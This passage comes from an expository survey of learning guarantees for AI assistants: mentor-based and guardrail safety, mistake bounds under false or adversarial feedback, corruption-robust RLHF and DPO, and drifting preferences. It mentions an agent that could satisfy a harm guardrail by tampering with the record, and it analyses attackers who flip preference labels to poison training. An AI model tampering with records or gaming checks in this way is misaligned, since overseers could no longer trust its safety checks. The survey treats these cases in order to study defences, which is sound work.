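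The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, although one always gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose the better one more often. But Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes or on the total number of requests for help, and they have a practical algorithm only for very simple classes of models.

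### Checking the risk of each action

An agent may also have a separate safety check, or guardrail, that rejects dangerous actions before the agent takes them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare estimating an action's harm to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, only one of them correct. If the guardrail averages the members' estimates, the wrong ones may outweigh the correct one. Using the highest estimate never understates the danger, but it lets any member block an action, however implausible that member's theory is.

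They compromise by considering only plausible theories. A theory is plausible if its credence is at least α times the combined credence of itself and all more credible theories. Suppose three theories have credences of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the probability of harm under them is 0.1%, 2% and 60% respectively. A guardrail with a limit of 5% would allow the action if it used the weighted average, which is about 0.9%. With α at 0.005, all three theories are plausible, so the guardrail uses the highest estimate, 60%, and rejects the action.

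If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest plausible estimate never understates the true risk of any action. Like a mixture's total error, this guarantee depends on the true theory's prior weight. For 1,024 equally weighted theories and a δ of 5%, α has to be below about 1 in 20,000. With α that small, a theory with very little support can block an action.

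Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in simulations where an agent repeatedly chose among ten options. Any reward above a hidden limit caused an explosion and ended the run. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With a high α, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average estimate.

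Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities failed often when it allowed a 10% risk per action. A run could last 25 rounds, and taking a 10% risk in each would give a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep the total risk to 5%, the limit per action would have to be about 0.2%. So a bound on the risk of each action does not by itself make a long run safe, and neither does a bound on the number of mistakes.

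A guardrail could also learn the wrong theory of harm. While the records are accurate, the theories "harm occurred" and "the record shows harm" fit the data equally well, so an agent might satisfy the guardrail by tampering with the record. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, both theories probably remain plausible until the record first fails. If the true theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt.

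In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the credences and search for the most alarming plausible theory, and its errors could invalidate the guarantee. The guardrail may also reject any number of harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help, as in Cohen and Hutter's work.

### Safe for a lifetime or only in the end

The online essay *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that it may be hard to guarantee safety except in the long run. If an agent correctly learns people's values from what it observes, and can learn almost any values, some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny chance that they will produce this sequence. The agent therefore can't be safe for its whole lifetime with probability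 1. In the long run, though, random bit flips average out, and a competent learner should be able to allow for them.

This argument rules out certainty but not a very high probability of safety, and the essay treats cosmic rays as a tolerable risk. One commenter objects that the title claims too much, because the lack of stronger results doesn't prove that they are impossible. The commenter expects a guarantee that by a given time the agent's behaviour is probably close to the best possible. But such a guarantee would limit only how badly the agent behaves after that time, and the agent could make a fatal error before then.

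Another commenter replies that delegative reinforcement learning is already safe "not just asymptotically". In this method, the agent acts only if it is confident enough that its advisor might take the same action, and otherwise lets the advisor act. The advisor must never make an irreversible error and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent's regret bound then depends on the number of hypotheses it considers, so it doesn't need to see the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy with similar assumptions, and note that it requires a finite number of states and hypotheses.

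To extend a guarantee of this kind beyond such simple worlds, the defender of delegative learning proposes assuming that, catastrophes aside, following the advisor never takes the agent so far from the best path that it cannot return. A critic objects that returning is usually impossible in the real world. The defender replies that most actions that seem reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could be approximately true, and the guarantee would then be approximate too.

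## False and adversarial feedback

A mentor protects an assistant only if the mentor's answers are true. Most mistake bounds also assume true feedback, although they let an adversary choose the cases. In Littlestone's model, the adversary can present the hardest possible series of requests, but some rule in the class must fit every correction he gives. These bounds no longer hold if the adversary can also falsify corrections. A guarantee against such an adversary covers deliberate attacks, such as someone submitting misleading ratings to change how a chatbot behaves, as well as accidental clicks and careless raters.

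### How one false label defeats halving

Suppose the ten-request assistant uses the halving algorithm, and its user wants to confirm purchases. On the first purchase, she clicks "go ahead" by accident. The assistant deletes the 512 rules that call for confirming purchases, including the one that matches her preferences. The other 512 rules all call for going ahead, so it makes the next purchase without asking. She corrects it, this time accurately, but her correction contradicts all the remaining rules, so the assistant deletes them too.

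The algorithm can't answer anything once its list is empty. A designer could make it ignore any feedback that would empty the list, but then it would get every later purchase wrong. In both cases, the limit of ten mistakes no longer holds because of one false label.

### Weighted majority

The weighted majority algorithm reduces a rule's influence instead of deleting the rule:

1. Give each of the N rules a weight of 1.
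2. When a case arrives, add up the weights behind each answer, and give the answer with the larger total.
3. When the feedback arrives, halve the weight of every rule that disagrees with it.

After the accidental click, this assistant wrongly makes the next purchase without asking, and perhaps the one after that. By then the user's true corrections have outweighed the false one, and the assistant asks before every purchase. The learner that sees only acceptable posts and tolerates false examples works similarly.

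To derive a bound, let M be the number of rounds in which the assistant's answer conflicts with the feedback. In each of these rounds, rules with at least half the total weight disagreed with the feedback. Halving their weight removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M such rounds the total is at most N(3/4)^M. If the best rule disagrees with the feedback m times, its weight is 1/2^m, which can't exceed the total:

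1/2^m ≤ N · (3/4)^M

Taking logarithms gives

M ≤ (m + log2 N) / log2(4/3) ≈ 2.41 (m + log2 N)

For 1,024 rules and five false labels, M is at most 36. M leaves out any wrong answer that a false label confirms, because the record then shows no conflict. Five false labels can hide at most five mistakes this way, so the assistant makes at most 41 real mistakes.

On a given run, weighted majority can make far fewer mistakes than its bound allows. In an example from Sauerwald's *Learning with Experts*, with ten rounds and three rules, the best rule makes three mistakes and weighted majority makes five, while the bound is 11.

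The designer can also choose a harsher or milder penalty than halving. The table gives the resulting limits on M for 1,024 rules, derived by the same argument.

| Each disagreement multiplies a rule's weight by | No false labels | 5 false labels | 1,000 false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 30 | 3,863 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 36 | 2,433 |
| 0.9 | 135 | 145 | 2,189 |

The best penalty is milder when false labels are more common, so the designer needs a rough estimate of how many to expect.

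Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1994), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, found weights that give a better worst-case bound than any fixed penalty. Their method can be understood as a form of halving that pairs each rule with every possible pattern of up to m false labels, treats each pair as a separate candidate, and takes a majority vote. The true rule, paired with the labels that were actually false, fits all the feedback. A rule that has used up most of its m allowed disagreements has few patterns that still fit the feedback, so it gets few votes. For 1,024 rules and five false labels, counting the pairs gives a worst-case bound of 26.

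An opponent can force a deterministic assistant to make at least twice as many errors as the best rule, however the designer sets the weights. The opponent presents only purchases and always declares the assistant's answer wrong, so the assistant errs in every round. Either "confirm first" or "go ahead" must match the feedback in at least half the rounds, so a rule that always gives that answer for purchases errs in at most half.

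### Random answers and regret

Randomising removes this factor of two. The assistant picks a rule at random according to the weights and gives that rule's answer, and the opponent must fix the feedback before the draw. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* proves that if the best rule errs k times and the class has Littlestone dimension d, the lowest expected number of errors a learner can guarantee is k plus a term of order √(kd) + d. The first term of the best deterministic bound is 2k.

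If no rule fits the user, k may keep growing with the number of rounds T. Since k is never more than T, the regret over a long run is at most on the order of √(dT).

A simple opponent shows why regret can't be much lower. He presents each of the ten request types 1,000 times and chooses all the feedback by coin toss, so any assistant is right about half the time. For each type, however, one of the two answers will come out ahead by luck, and that answer is right about 513 times on average. Over all ten types, the best rule in hindsight therefore beats the assistant by about 126 rounds. A randomised weighted majority with a penalty suited to 10,000 rounds keeps the expected regret below 187, so 126 is close to the most the opponent can force.

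### Comparisons with some of the answers flipped

People often find it easier to compare two options than to correct one. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and finds out only how well that option did. In a dueling bandit problem, it picks two options each time and finds out only which one the person prefers. An assistant that repeatedly shows its user two hotels and records her choice faces a dueling bandit problem.

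*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies an adversary who sees both options and the person's true choice, and may then flip the label that records the choice. The adversary can flip at most C labels in T rounds, and C is called the corruption budget. Each option has d known attributes, and its value to the person is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The person doesn't always choose the better option, but is more likely to when the difference in value is larger. Regret is the total shortfall in value, over all rounds, of both options shown compared with the best one available.

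A false label does the most damage when the learner has little other evidence on the same question. If the assistant has seen hundreds of choices between cheap and expensive hotels, one more false choice hardly matters. If it has never seen a choice between a quiet hotel and a central one, a single false label could determine its view. The algorithm therefore computes an uncertainty score for each comparison from the attributes of earlier pairs, and gives the comparison a weight of

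min(1, α / uncertainty)

With α = 0.1, a price comparison with an uncertainty of 0.1 gets full weight, and a location comparison with an uncertainty of 1 gets a tenth of that weight. Later location comparisons get more weight as the uncertainty falls. The weight doesn't depend on the label, so the algorithm doesn't have to identify which labels are false.

This rule caps the influence of any label at α, so C false labels can shift the estimate by at most αC, in the learner's own measure of distance. Di and colleagues set α to about √d/C. The total shift is then about √d, which is no larger than the error that the person's own randomness would cause anyway. The disadvantage is that the algorithm also discounts honest comparisons. Overall, regret is at most on the order of

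d√T + dC

ignoring logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how strongly choices reflect differences in value. Di and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for runs of at least dC rounds, so no algorithm can do substantially better against this adversary.

The dC term is unavoidable because the adversary can hide a good option. Suppose one of d options is much better than the rest, and the adversary falsifies only comparisons that involve it. The learner doesn't know which option is hidden, so it has to try every option about C times to exhaust the adversary's budget, and almost all those trials go to inferior options.

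The two terms are added, not multiplied. For ten attributes and 10,000 rounds, d√T is 1,000. Fifty false labels add about 500, and the corruption term becomes the larger of the two only above 100 false labels. For a related problem with numerical rewards, an earlier algorithm had a bound on the order of dC√T, which would be 50,000 with the same ten attributes, 10,000 rounds and fifty false labels.

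The algorithm needs an upper limit on C in advance. If the designer sets the limit at √T, the protection doesn't increase the order of the regret, because dC is then no larger than d√T. But if the adversary flips more labels than the designer allowed for, the guarantee becomes useless. Di and colleagues cite a proof that an algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean feedback can't also guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T once C exceeds the order of √T. If the adversary has to decide before seeing the learner's choice, a general method can adapt to an unknown C.

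### Errors that fade with experience

Most users aren't adversaries, and their answers may improve as they discover what they like. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, ask whether this makes learning easier. In their model, an error shifts the apparent difference in value between two options, which changes the probability of each choice but doesn't directly flip the choice. The shift in round t is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1, so the total over T rounds is at most on the order of T^ρ.

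They prove that regret must be at least on the order of d times the larger of √T and T^ρ, even if the learner knows ρ. Their algorithm achieves this bound up to logarithmic factors. If ρ is 0.5, errors shrink to a hundredth of their original size by round 10,000, and the order of the regret is the same as with perfect feedback. If ρ is 0.75, errors shrink only to a tenth by then, and T^ρ is 1,000, ten times √T.

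So a fading error appears to do as much harm as an arbitrary one with the same total. Cheng and colleagues say this cautiously because their options vary continuously and have a different kind of value function from those of Di and colleagues, so the two lower bounds aren't directly comparable.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The comparisons often come from several sources, including paid raters, experts and other AI models, some of which may be consistently biased.

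Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M sources that all label the same comparisons over K episodes. Each source has a corruption budget, ω, which limits the total difference between its preference probabilities and an ideal rater's over all the episodes. When the learner knows how its actions affect the world, the regret grows like √(K/M) + ω. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on K, M and ω.

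For 10,000 episodes and an ω of 10, these formulas give a regret of about 110 with one source, 60 with four and 20 with a hundred. More sources reduce the first term but not the second. A learner that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can have regret on the order of ω√K, or 1,000 in this example, because it becomes too confident in a biased estimate and keeps acting on it. Shi and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by discounting uncertain comparisons, much as Di and colleagues' does.

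An average can also hide rare disasters, so a developer may care more about the worst cases. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) judge a policy by its average result over the worst fraction α of outcomes. They extend the weighting method to this measure and get a regret on the order of

d√(K/α) + dC/α

again ignoring the constant for how strongly choices reflect value. If α is 0.2, the first term is about 2.2 times as large as for an ordinary average, but the corruption term is five times as large, because the adversary can concentrate his false labels on the outcomes that count. When α is 1, the formula has the same form as Di and colleagues' optimal bound. For smaller values, Ni and Lai prove only the upper bound, so the factor of 1/α on corruption may be avoidable.

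They also ran simulations with 6,000 episodes, 20 false labels and four styles of attack. With the weights, average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700. A version that allowed for corruption but weighted every comparison equally had about twice as much regret. A third method, which made no allowance for corruption, sometimes had lower regret than either. But with 80 false labels, its range of plausible rewards failed to contain the true reward in every trial, so a supervisor couldn't have trusted its uncertainty estimate.

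### Training on a fixed set of comparisons

The learners above collect comparisons as they act. Developers often train on a fixed dataset instead, and an attacker may already have altered part of it. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study this problem for several interacting agents in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*. They measure how much the agents could still gain in total by each changing its own strategy. If an attacker alters a fraction ε of the data, this potential gain is roughly proportional to ε, provided that the data cover every relevant kind of behaviour. They describe this dependence on ε as optimal. If the data cover only a good joint strategy and the ways a single agent could depart from it, the potential gain grows like √ε. That matches a 2025 result by Mandal and colleagues for a single agent, but Nika and colleagues don't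 show that it is the best possible.

For ε = 1%, ignoring constants, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.1. More data of the same quality reduces the error from having a limited sample, but not these two rates. To get a better result, a developer has to lower the share of false data or improve coverage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular way to train a language model on comparisons between answers without fitting a separate reward model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence for a simplified form of DPO, in which the log-odds between two answers depend linearly on the model's weights. In this form, flipping a label changes that pair's contribution to the training gradient by a fixed amount that depends on how different the two answers are. The developer can calculate this amount for every pair without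 knowing which labels are false. The defence deletes the K pairs that could do the most damage, where K is the largest number of false labels the developer expects. A softer version keeps all the pairs but gives the riskiest ones less weight.

Yang and colleagues bound how far the defended training can end up from ordinary DPO on clean data, however long it runs, if the weights stay within a bounded region. They don't prove a matching lower bound. By the same calculation, K flips can shift ordinary DPO's average gradient, which sets the direction of its next training step, by at most the sum of the K largest scores divided by the number of pairs. The closed-form limit for the defended version includes this amount and adds more, because deleting honest pairs also distorts training. It therefore doesn't show that deleting pairs helps, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't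 rank methods. In their experiments, deletion helped most when the attacker had flipped the highest-scoring pairs.

### When a constant share of the feedback is false

In the additive bounds, false feedback does little harm per round if the total amount grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Fifty false labels may matter over 10,000 rounds but hardly matter over a million. If false labels make up a constant share of the feedback, the corruption term grows as fast as the number of rounds, and the error rate need not approach zero.

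No algorithm can fix this without further assumptions. Suppose one request in ten is a purchase, and an attacker replaces the feedback on every purchase with a coin toss. About half of those labels are then false, or 5% of all feedback. The assistant receives the same feedback whether the user wants to confirm purchases or not. For at least one of these two possible users, it will be wrong on at least half of all purchases on average, or 5% of all requests, however long it runs. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, in RLHF, if ω can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly.

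Low regret may be misleading when feedback is false. If an attacker falsifies most of the feedback on purchases, the rule that best fits the feedback is wrong about purchases. Regret is measured against that rule, so an assistant that follows it has no regret.

A constant share of false labels does much less harm when the errors follow a known pattern. If the user misclicks on 20% of requests, independently each time, most of her answers to 100 purchase requests will almost certainly be right. The attacker succeeds with only 5% false labels because he concentrates them on one type of request.

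### Trusted checks and independent raters

A few reliable labels can restore a finite mistake bound. If a trusted person checks a random tenth of the rounds, and the assistant runs the halving algorithm on those rounds alone, it makes at most 100 mistakes on average. This bound holds even if the attacker falsifies all the unchecked labels. The approach resembles Plaut and colleagues' learner, which asks for occasional feedback.

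This requires that the checks are always right and that one of the rules fits the user. The attacker also must not know in advance which rounds the checker will choose, or he could save the difficult cases for the unchecked rounds.

Checks can also provide the limit on false labels that most of these algorithms need. If a developer checks 100 random comparisons from a dataset of 10,000 and finds no false labels, the developer can be 95% confident that the dataset contains fewer than about 300. That is still a large number to defend against, and a tighter limit requires checking more comparisons. A false label can also be hard to identify, because an honest person may choose differently when asked again.

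Another option is to have several people label each case and take the majority. If each of three raters is wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With five raters, this falls to 0.9%. But if an attacker controls one of the three and always gives the wrong answer, the majority is wrong whenever either of the others is wrong, which happens 19% of the time, compared with 10% for a single honest rater.

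Shi and colleagues must assume independence to get the √(K/M) term. This is a strong assumption, and even when it holds, the raters' average bias remains. If all the raters follow the same ambiguous instructions, they may all misjudge the same cases, and adding more raters won't help. Extra raters also help little with personal preferences, since other people don't know whether a particular user wants to confirm her travel bookings.

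The assistant could ask the user herself several times. Ni and Lai cite a defence of this kind, which works if the attacker can falsify only a limited number of answers about each case. It doesn't correct a misunderstanding that she repeats in every answer. An assistant that has learned to follow the majority of her answers and disregard occasional contradictions will also be slow to believe her when she has really changed her mind.

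## Preferences and rules that change over time

If a user wants to confirm travel bookings in January but no longer cares by June, no single rule fits all her feedback. The halving algorithm deletes her June rule in January and her January rule in June, so its list of rules ends up empty, as it did after a single false label.

### Why the total can't stay finite

If the user may change her mind any number of times, there is no finite bound on the assistant's mistakes. An opponent can declare every answer wrong, because the user's wishes can change whenever needed to make that feedback true. Randomising does not help the assistant much, because if a coin toss decides the user's wish before each purchase, every assistant is wrong half the time on average. Any guarantee must therefore depend on how often, or how far, the user's wishes change.

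If the target in the ten-request example changes 12 times, there are 13 periods. The opponent can force ten mistakes in each period, as he can with a fixed target, for a total of 130. An assistant that knows when the target changes can limit its mistakes to 130 by restarting the halving algorithm at each change.

In this example, the assistant doesn't need to know when the changes happen. It can repeat the user's latest answer for each request type. It is then wrong only when a type is new or the user's wish has changed since that type last came up, so it makes at most 13 mistakes per type.

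This works because an answer about one type gives no information about the others. With the 1,024 severity thresholds, the assistant has to generalise from old answers to new cases, so it must decide which old answers still count. One solution is to run the halving algorithm and restart it whenever the list becomes empty. If feedback is true, that happens only when the threshold has changed since the last restart, so there are at most 12 restarts. The assistant makes at most 11 mistakes before each restart and at most ten after the last one, so it makes at most 142 in total.

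False labels can also empty the list, and each one can then cause 11 mistakes. With 1,000 false labels in 10,000 rounds, the limit on mistakes is higher than the number of rounds.

### Sharing weight between rules

Weighted majority tolerates false labels but adapts slowly to change. If the user has wanted to confirm 200 purchases in a row, the rules for buying without confirmation have lost half their weight 200 times. If she then stops wanting to confirm, the assistant will be wrong about roughly the next 200 purchases, until the two sets of rules have equal weight.

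Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth solved this problem in 1998 with the fixed-share method, which never lets a rule's weight get too small:

1. Give each of the N rules a weight of 1/N, and answer with the weighted majority.
2. When the feedback arrives, halve the weight of every rule that disagrees with it. Call the result v.
3. Let every rule keep a fraction 1 − α of its weight and divide the rest equally among the other rules.

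The new weight of rule i is therefore

(1 − α)·v_i + α/(N − 1) · (the sum of v_j over all other rules j)

With α at 0.0012, the assistant in the purchase example makes about ten mistakes after the change instead of 200.

The third step leaves the total weight unchanged, so the earlier argument for weighted majority still applies. After M rounds in which the assistant's answer conflicts with the feedback, the total is at most (3/4)^M. The user's current rule always has some of this weight. It halves with each false label and shrinks by a factor of 1 − α in an ordinary round. When the user switches to another rule, the new one receives at least α/(N − 1) of the old one's weight. For k changes and m false labels in T rounds, this gives

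M · log2(4/3) ≤ log2 N + k log2(N − 1) + k log2(1/α) + (T − 1 − k) log2(1/(1 − α)) + m

The best value of α is k/(T − 1), so the designer needs a rough idea of how many changes to expect. For 1,024 rules and 12 changes in 10,000 rounds, the first two terms add up to 130, the same as the limit with known change times. The next two add up to 134, which is the increase in the limit from not knowing when the changes happen. This increase grows slowly with the length of the run, by about 40 if the run is ten times as long.

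M is at most 635 when there are no false labels, so restarting after a contradiction gives a better guarantee in that case. If there are 1,000 false labels, M is at most 3,044, but the restarting assistant has no useful limit.

### Slow drift

Preferences may also shift gradually. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies a learner whose cases come independently from a fixed distribution. From one round to the next, the right answer may change for at most a fraction Δ of cases. The learner must choose how many recent examples, m, to use, and it picks the rule that best fits them.

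A short window contains too few examples to determine the rule, while a long one includes outdated answers. The table shows both effects for a threshold on a continuous scale when Δ is 1 in 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Examples used | Error from having few examples | Error from old examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

For a class of VC dimension d and a drift rate Δ, the best window has about √(d/Δ) examples, and the error rate is on the order of √(dΔ log(1/Δ)). A more complicated method removes the logarithm. Hanneke and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, for common classes such as linear separators, no algorithm can improve on this square-root dependence. The error rate therefore doubles if preferences drift four times as fast.

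These errors never stop, unlike the errors in learning a fixed threshold. Learning a fixed threshold produces fewer than 20 expected mistakes in the first 10,000 random requests. With the drift in the table, the error rate stays around 1%, or roughly 100 mistakes in every 10,000 requests.

A designer usually doesn't know the drift rate, and it may vary. Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that uses the data to choose the window. It looks back as far as it can while some rule still fits nearly all the examples, and its error rate is about as low as if it had known the drift in advance. The guarantee also covers occasional sudden jumps.

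If the total drift grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so does the number of mistakes. For linear separators in the plane, this condition is also necessary. In the proof, a coin toss before each round decides whether the line that separates the two answers turns by a small angle. The learner can't know the result of the toss, so it is wrong on about half of the cases that fall in the slice between the line's two possible positions. If the total size of these slices grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the number of mistakes does too.

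For linear separators and evenly spread cases, Hanneke and colleagues describe a fast algorithm that requires supervisors to label only the cases it selects. With ten dimensions and a drift of 1 in 100,000 per round, its error rate and the share of rounds that require a label are both about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding error rate for an earlier fast method was about 10%.

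### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Ordinary regret compares a system with the best fixed rule, so it is a poor standard when preferences change. If a user wants to confirm her first 50 travel bookings but not the next 50, an assistant that is wrong half the time has no regret, because every fixed rule for travel does just as badly. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) calls the comparison with a fixed rule inappropriate when the best policy may change, and uses dynamic regret instead. Dynamic regret is the system's total loss minus the total loss from making the best choice in every round.

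A bound on dynamic regret needs a limit on how much the target moves. If θ_t is the list of the user's weights in round t, the variation budget B limits the sum of all the changes:

‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B

A budget of 2 for total change allows one jump of length 2 or 2,000 steps of length 0.001. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) credits Besbes and colleagues with sharp bounds under such budgets in 2015. It adds that much less work exists on recovering a person's hidden objectives while those objectives drift, a problem Amin and colleagues solved for fixed weights.

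A learner can stay within reach of a moving target by starting again every H rounds. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) analyses a recommender of this kind. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its dynamic regret is at most on the order of

HB + dT/√H

The first term comes from using old data, and the second from relearning the user's d weights after every restart. The two terms are equal when H is (dT/B)^(2/3), which makes the regret on the order of d^(2/3) B^(1/3) T^(2/3), matching a known lower bound.

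With ten weights, a million rounds and a budget B of 10, the learner should restart every 10,000 rounds, and its regret is on the order of 100,000. With a fixed target, the regret would be on the order of d√T, which is 10,000 here. If the budget is eight times as large, the learner should restart four times as often, and the regret doubles. If B grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does the regret.

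### Training on old and new comparisons

Direct preference optimization treats a comparison from three years ago exactly like one from yesterday. If people's preferences have changed in the meantime, the older comparisons act like false labels. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version called Non-Stationary DPO, which gives less weight to older comparisons. At the current time T, the training loss for a comparison made at time t is multiplied by

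γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a comparison loses about half its weight in 14 time steps. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

For their theorem, Son and colleagues set

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

so faster drift means faster forgetting. With n comparisons, the shortfall in expected reward under current preferences is then at most on the order of d·B^(1/2)·n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms. Sixteen times as much data halves this limit if B stays the same. With unchanging preferences, standard methods need only four times as much. The theorem assumes that the developer knows B, that the data cover all relevant kinds of answer and every time step, and that the log-odds between answers depend linearly on the model's weights.

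Son and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated preference with eight weights, which stayed fixed for 33 steps, turned gradually for 33, then stayed fixed again. The total movement is about 3.1, so the formula gives a γ of about 0.94. The final accuracy was similar for all values of γ from 0.5 to 0.9. A method that used only the most recent comparisons did about as well but took longer to train, and ordinary DPO did worst.

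Further experiments involved fine-tuning Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter language model. In one experiment, the labels gradually shifted from the survey answers of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The new method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt didn't help much. In another experiment, a second scoring model replaced the first partway through the data. The new method's advantage reached about 20% when the two scoring models disagreed on most comparisons and the switch came late. When they disagreed less, or there was no switch, the methods performed about equally well.

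These experiments show that discounting works when preferences have changed and the developer knows roughly how. All the changes were artificial, and in one set of tests Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

DPO keeps a model close to a fixed reference model. *ATLAS* (2026) argues that when preferences drift, this can cause an error that grows in proportion to time, so it updates the reference during training. Its regret bound covers a simplified problem with a finite set of actions and leaves out the test that decides whether to accept a new reference. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) handles changes within a conversation by varying how closely the model must follow its reference from turn to turn.

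Language models can also fail to take account of a change described in their input. *HorizonBench* (2026) gave 25 models a user's history and asked which of five responses suited her current preferences. All 25 did worse when a preference had changed than when it had not, by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they were wrong, they all chose the response that fitted her old preference more often than the 25% expected by chance. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, but the absolute scores are hard to interpret because the test kept only questions that five other models had got wrong without the history.

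### Limits that move

A user's rules may include limits that the assistant must never exceed, such as a daily spending limit. An assistant with low dynamic regret can still exceed them sometimes. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025) show in *Safety in the Face of Adversity* that a learner can avoid all violations if the limits change slowly.

They write the constraint in round t as g_t(x) ≤ 0, where x is the action. The learner finds out g_t only after it has acted, but it knows that the value for any action changes by at most δ between rounds. It therefore chooses an action that would have met the last constraint with a margin of δ. Then

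g_t(x) ≤ g_(t−1)(x) + δ ≤ 0

For example, if yesterday's spending limit was $100 and the limit moves by at most $5 a day, the assistant can safely spend up to $95 today.

The margin reduces the learner's performance somewhat. Let V be the total variation of the constraints, δT, plus that of the losses. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upward at no less than some fixed positive rate, dynamic regret is at most on the order of √(VT). With unchanging losses, 10,000 rounds and a δ of 0.0001, this bound is about 100, ignoring constants. With a δ of 0.01 it is about 1,000, and if δ stays at that level, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

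The simplest version of the method solves a full constrained problem in every round. A faster version adds a penalty for coming close to the limit. It raises the penalty in large steps when an action comes within δ of the limit and lowers it in small steps otherwise. Hamoud and colleagues prove that no single step size meets both of their safety conditions. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, regret grows like V^(1/3) T^(2/3) for the simple version and V^(1/7) T^(6/7) for the fast one. With V = 1 and 10,000 rounds, these expressions equal about 460 and 2,700.

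The guarantee requires a safe first action and, in every round, at least one action that meets the constraint with some room to spare. The learner must also see the whole constraint after each action, while a real user might only object to one particular purchase. The guarantee doesn't cover the ten-request example, because the switch from "go ahead" to "confirm first" is sudden, and an assistant can't be sure to comply with a ban it hasn't heard of yet.

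### Change or noise

So far, an opponent or a formula has determined how the target moves. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people's moral judgments change. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and decided which patient in each pair should receive a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the expected years of life gained, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The sessions were spread over up to two weeks, and the analysis covers the 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

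On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when some facts favored one option and some favored the other. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each participant's choices in each session. A participant's models agreed less as the time between sessions increased, although the correlation was weak.

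The instability made people harder to predict. The researchers compared 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable with 147 for whom both were stable. For models trained on one participant's choices with a method related to DPO, the error rate was 0.16 higher in the unstable group. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices, it was 0.05 higher, though this model made more errors than the individual models in every group. In three out of four tests, errors in the unstable group also became more frequent as time passed since training.

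Random answers can't be predicted, so they could explain much of the higher error rate, but the growing errors suggest that some participants did change how they decided. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices over a few days, so the study is weak evidence about doctors or about changes over years.

The right response depends on whether the user misclicked or changed her preference. If she misclicks on 20% of purchases, an assistant that always repeats her latest answer will keep being wrong 20% of the time. Following the majority of her last 200 answers avoids almost all of these mistakes, but the assistant may need 100 more purchases to notice a real change.

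Feedback alone can't show whether a user has changed her mind or made a slip, because any record fits both explanations. She may have answered accurately every time, with her wishes changing whenever her answers did, or she may have had one wish throughout and made a slip each time she answered otherwise. A learner therefore has to assume how common changes and slips are. Suppose the assistant is sure that the user wants to confirm travel bookings, but she then says "go ahead" several times in a row. If it assumes a 1% chance of a change before each booking and a 5% chance of a slip, its credence that she has changed her mind is 16% after one such answer and 80% after two. If it assumes a 0.1% chance of a change and a 20% chance of a slip, its credence is only 2% after two answers and doesn't pass 50% until the fifth.

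The variation budget and the corruption budget are assumptions of this kind. A single "go ahead" in the middle of many requests for confirmation can count as one false label or two changes of mind, depending on how the designer sets the budgets.

### When the system changes the person

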